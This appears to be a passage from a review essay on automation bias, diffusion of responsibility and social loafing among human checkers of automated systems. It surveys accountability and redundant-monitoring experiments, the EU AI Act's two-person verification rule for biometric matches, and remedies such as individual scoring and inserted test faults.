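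But the number of actions changes the task. A person with one option has less to read and less to decide, so her decision time would differ even if she felt fully responsible. Her lower rating may also accurately reflect how little choice she had. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* notes that coercion alters people's experience of being the author of an action, even when no partner shares the responsibility.

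| | What differed between conditions | Responsibility | Effort | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onnasch and Panayotidis | Human or robot partner, separate or shared output | – | Own rating | Bags filled, mistakes |
| Cymek and colleagues | Working alone or after a robot | One rating at the end | Area, time, own rating | Defects found |
| Ciardo and colleagues | Playing alone or with a robot, pump or person | Felt control only | – | Points lost |
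| Dell'Acqua | No AI, or AI of differing accuracy | Asked, result not reported | Time, clicks | Correct decisions |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | AI or human teammate in a story | Rated after an imagined mistake | – | – |
| *Don't blame me* | Number of actions on offer | Rated for overseer, system and developer | Decision time | Correct decisions |

None of these experiments varied who was accountable for the result while keeping the aid the same. The circuit-board task would need the fewest changes to test this, since it already measures responsibility, effort and errors, but it would require far more people. If shared responsibility reduced careful searching by a fifth of a standard deviation, an experiment would need about 390 inspectors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

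## Accountability and adding more human checkers

If people misuse automated aids because responsibility diffuses, making one person accountable for the result should reduce misuse, and adding people to share the task should increase it. Researchers have tested the first prediction by telling participants they would have to justify their work, and the second by having two people monitor the same automated system.

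The tests of the first prediction vary accountability, which differs slightly from responsibility. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI-based personnel selection, describes accountability as an obligation, often imposed by the law or an employer, to explain and justify a decision. Responsibility has more to do with the duty to complete a task, and people can take it on voluntarily. An employer can make a recruiter accountable by announcing a review of her decisions, but she may still not feel responsible for them.

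### Expecting to justify one's decisions

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the main experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias*, in 2000. Students flew a simple flight simulation with an automated aid that sometimes failed to announce an event or gave a wrong instruction. Some expected to justify their overall performance, and others only one part of it, such as the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or how well they tracked a moving target. A control group had nothing to justify. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors.

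Accountability therefore helped when people had to answer for their checking. A student who expects questions about her tracking has good reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid. Similarly, a hospital that reviews how fast its pharmacists clear prescriptions may speed them up without making them check more.

The result fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence that diffused responsibility caused the errors, because the accountable students also had more to lose from a mistake. A better test would also hold people accountable for the same task without an aid. If accountability works by reversing the diffusion of responsibility, it should help people with an aid more than people without one.

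Making professionals accountable did not significantly improve their performance in *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998). In that study, 25 airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. But pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation had double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

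Neither finding is strong. If the researchers split 25 pilots about evenly, they had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was larger than about 1.1 standard deviations. Airline pilots also answer for their flying every day, so the control group may have felt accountable too. The second finding may not be causal, because a conscientious pilot might both check more and describe herself as accountable.

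The closest link between felt responsibility and misuse comes from *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA. Forty students completed a similar simulation with an aid and 40 without one. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 and students without it missed 0.18. On a questionnaire afterward, students with the aid who agreed more strongly that it had let them "off-load responsibility" tended to have made more omission errors (a correlation of .44) and more commission errors (.66).

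However, students' belief that the aid made them more accurate correlated with errors almost as strongly (.44 and .59), so the social explanation fits these figures about as well as the motivational one. The effort students reported did not correlate significantly with either kind of error, and students with and without the aid reported trying equally hard. Students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than those without it, though they might have if they had moved their attention from the gauges to tracking.

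More recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the better one, but not when students were held accountable. Accountable students may have stopped following the worse aid's mistakes, but the gap would also close if accountability made students reject more of the better aid's correct answers. The groups were also small, with only about 13 students in each of the four.

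Accountability can even encourage misuse, because people who have to defend a decision may choose whichever is easiest to defend. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people sometimes decide less well when they anticipate what a third party would prefer. A manager who expects the auditors to respect the software's estimate has a reason to adopt it even if she doubts it. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent, though this greater cooperation doesn't show that they knew when the agent was right.

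Merely reminding people of their responsibility may not make them check more thoroughly. In the personnel experiment, participants who read that the AI system could make errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly than those who read only general information, but participants who read that they were responsible for the decision did not.

### What a second checker can add

A second checker helps less if sharing the task makes each person check less carefully than they would alone. If two people each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of cases. But if sharing the task raises each person's miss rate to about 45%, the pair misses 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, which is no better than one person checking alone.

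In general, the second checker stops being useful when each person's miss rate rises to the square root of what it would be alone:

| Faults one person misses when working alone | Miss rate at which two people do no better | Drop in the faults each person finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 22% | 18% |
| 20% | 45% | 31% |
| 50% | 71% | 41% |

The better inspectors perform alone, the less their effort has to drop before pairing them no longer helps. An organisation that pairs its most careful inspectors can therefore tolerate the least loafing.

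In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan used similar reasoning to argue that more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Suppose one guard detects 90% of intrusions and each additional guard lowers every guard's detection rate by 15 percentage points. Two or three guards together would detect 94%, but four would detect 91% and five only 83%.

### Two people monitoring one automated system

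Skitka's report also describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. It compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" tracked the target and pressed all the buttons, while the "co-pilot" did multiplication problems. Both members had to watch for events that the aid failed to announce. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six such events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure.

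A miss rate of 1.85 in six is 31%. Two people who monitored independently, and as carefully as one person alone, would have missed only about 10%. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected an improvement that large. For the pair to miss 31%, each member, working independently, would have had to miss 56%. But the researchers recorded only the pilot's responses, so loafing is just one possible explanation. The co-pilot may have been too busy with multiplication to monitor, or may have noticed an event and not spoken up in time, which would be a coordination loss.

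The evidence from professional crews is less direct. Mosier and others found no obvious benefit of teamwork in a 2001 study of aircrews. Skitka mentions a companion simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center that had two-person crews but no comparable group flying alone. Without that group, researchers can see that errors persist with two pilots but cannot tell how many the second pilot prevented.

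Researchers have to observe the checking itself to find out whether people loaf. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, observed how 36 people checked an automated system in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. The system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and announced what it would do. Participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two readings, while also doing mental arithmetic and changing coolant. Some monitored the system alone, while others thought a partner at the next workstation was monitoring it too and knew that only their joint performance would count.

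On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner each checked 85. Together, the partners covered 125. If they had checked independently and each as often as a person working alone, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore eliminated roughly half of the improvement that a second person could have brought.

Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing fully cancelled the benefit, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. With so few participants, that doesn't show the benefit was zero. Their test also seems to count each pair's score twice, once for each member, which makes the comparison look more precise than it is. But the trend over the 48-minute session supports their pessimism. The pairs did better at first, but most of their advantage disappeared as people working alone checked more and people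 with a partner checked less.

The questionnaire gives little evidence that feeling less responsible caused the drop in effort. People with a partner were much less likely to agree that they were solely responsible for monitoring, but the experimenters had just told them that they were not. The groups did not differ significantly in how liable or motivated they said they felt.

Domeinski and others (2007) and Manzey and others (2013) had also found that people checked an automated system less often, and were more likely to miss its failures, when they believed a partner was checking it too. However, people working alone in those experiments performed so close to the maximum that pairs could hardly have done better, so the results could not show whether adding a second person improved performance.

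In two experiments, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) compared people who monitored an automated system alone with people who had a partner. Some of those with a partner expected the researchers to evaluate only the team, while others also expected feedback on their own performance. Those who expected only a team evaluation checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and as pairs they did no better than one person. Those who also expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than individuals.

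A 25% drop is barely enough to produce the first result. If a person working alone finds 80% of failures and each partner in a pair finds 60%, the two together still find 84%, provided they work independently. The drop cancels the whole benefit of a second person only if a person working alone finds at least 89% of failures.

The 2018 experiments show that people put in less effort when they share a task, and that evaluating them individually can restore that effort, much as individual microphones did in the shouting experiments. But everyone in the 2018 experiments had an automated system, including the people working alone. The results are therefore evidence that people loaf when they share the job of monitoring a machine with other people. The experiments were not designed to test whether people also loaf because the machine shares the work.

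### Loafing, compensation and double checks

A second checker could instead make people work harder, since people sometimes compensate for a weak partner. The 2016 experiment gave participants little reason to do this, because partitions hid the partner's screen and participants weren't told how well the partner was doing. An average could also hide compensation if some people did extra work while others did much less. To separate compensation from reduced effort, researchers have to let participants find out how good their partner is.

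In a 2022 experiment on sequential double checks by Cymek and Manzey, summarised in *Lean back or lean in?*, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checkers saw that the first made almost no mistakes, they checked less and less often. They then missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

The decline in checking looks like loafing in response to a capable partner. Feeling dispensable explains it better than diffused responsibility does, because responsibility was shared from the first product, while checking declined as people gained experience of their partner's work. If people also compensate for poor partners, those who follow a careless first checker should check more than they would alone. An employer who wants a thorough second check might therefore do better not to reveal how good the first checker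 is.

### When both checkers rely on the same aid

Even two people who both keep up their effort can miss the same faults if they rely on the same aid. Suppose a factory's scanner marks 80 out of every 100 faults. An inspector overlooks 5% of the marked faults and 80% of the unmarked ones, so he misses 4 marked faults and 16 unmarked ones, or 20 in total. A second inspector works in another room with the same scanner and has the same miss rates.

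Of every 100 faults, both inspectors miss 0.2 that the scanner marked and 12.8 that it didn't (20 × 0.8 × 0.8), for a total of 13. They would miss four if their mistakes were independent. A third inspector would reduce the total to about 10, whereas three inspectors whose mistakes were independent would miss fewer than one. Almost all the remaining faults are ones the scanner failed to mark.

More effort would help if the inspectors overlook unmarked faults because they hardly look for them, but not if the faults are hard for both people and scanners to see. Another option is to have the second inspector work without the scanner. If she misses 20% of all faults, regardless of which ones the scanner marks, the pair is back to missing four in 100.

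### The two-person rule in Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is based on the idea that a second checker makes decisions safer. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to override the system's output and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely on that output automatically.

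The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a railway station with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not apply to systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates. EU or national law can also waive it as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which could exempt many of the main users.

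These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The 2 December 2027 date applies to the listed uses, which include biometric identification.

Because both officers have to confirm a match, a wrong match leads to action only if both accept it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the probability of this is the product of their individual rates of accepting wrong matches. But requiring both to agree also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each officer wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, again with unrelated mistakes, together they will confirm only 81% of them. The rule doesn't reduce omission errors, since nobody reviews a wanted person whom the software fails to flag.

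How well the rule works will depend partly on what "separately" means in practice. The article does not expressly forbid the second officer from seeing the first one's answer. If she sees it, she is in the same position as the second checker in the 2022 experiment. Both officers also start from the same match, and because the software proposes people who resemble each other, a resemblance that fools one officer may well fool the other.

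The Act's preamble suggests that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. But the benefit in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* came from people expecting feedback on their own performance, which a log alone does not provide.

The requirement about awareness has some experimental support. In Skitka's crew study, students who learned about omission and commission errors in training followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Simply telling students that they must verify every instruction was less effective (3.31). The students who had learned about the errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the others. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

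Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects to such rules more generally. He argues that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm. On this view, a two-person rule could mainly provide a second person to blame. The 2018 experiments suggest a less pessimistic conclusion, because pairs outperformed individuals when each member expected feedback. But the participants were monitoring a simulated plant, so an organisation that checks faces would have to show that the same holds for its own staff.

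### Comparing the remedies

Individual scoring is the remedy for loafing between partners that has the most direct evidence, but it requires somebody to know the right answers. Suppose an officer reviews 200 proposed matches a month and four of them are wrong. Even if her employer later finds out which four, one month's score is weak evidence of how well she checks. An officer who catches 80% of wrong matches will catch all four in 41% of months, and one who catches 60% will do so in 13%.

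Inserting known faults into the workload solves this problem. Airport security services do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. If the officer's employer inserts 20 known false matches a month, it can estimate a catch rate of 80% with a standard error of nine percentage points.

Inserted faults also make checking more worthwhile. In the earlier factory example, an inspector working after a very good scanner needed 250 careful checks to find one defect. If the factory adds known defects to another 2% of items, she needs only 50. This would give her more reason to look even if she had never felt less responsible. However, the extra cases take time, and staff may learn to spot only the inserted kind. Someone also has to make sure that nobody acts on an inserted false match.

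Checkers would depend less on the same system if each judged separately before seeing its answer. An officer could compare the face from the camera with several similar faces, without knowing which one the software had chosen, and decide whether any matched. This would take longer, and she might agree less often with the system when it was right, as the radiologists who answered first did. That may be acceptable where the main purpose is to prevent action against the wrong person.

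Scoring does not make two people's mistakes independent, and a separate judgement can still be careless, so an organisation needs to know which problem it has, and inserted faults can help it find out. If officers each accept 20% of the inserted false matches when working alone but 45% when two share the work, they are probably loafing. If each still accepts 20% when sharing the work, but both accept the same 13% instead of the 4% expected by chance, their mistakes are correlated, and separate first judgements are the better remedy.
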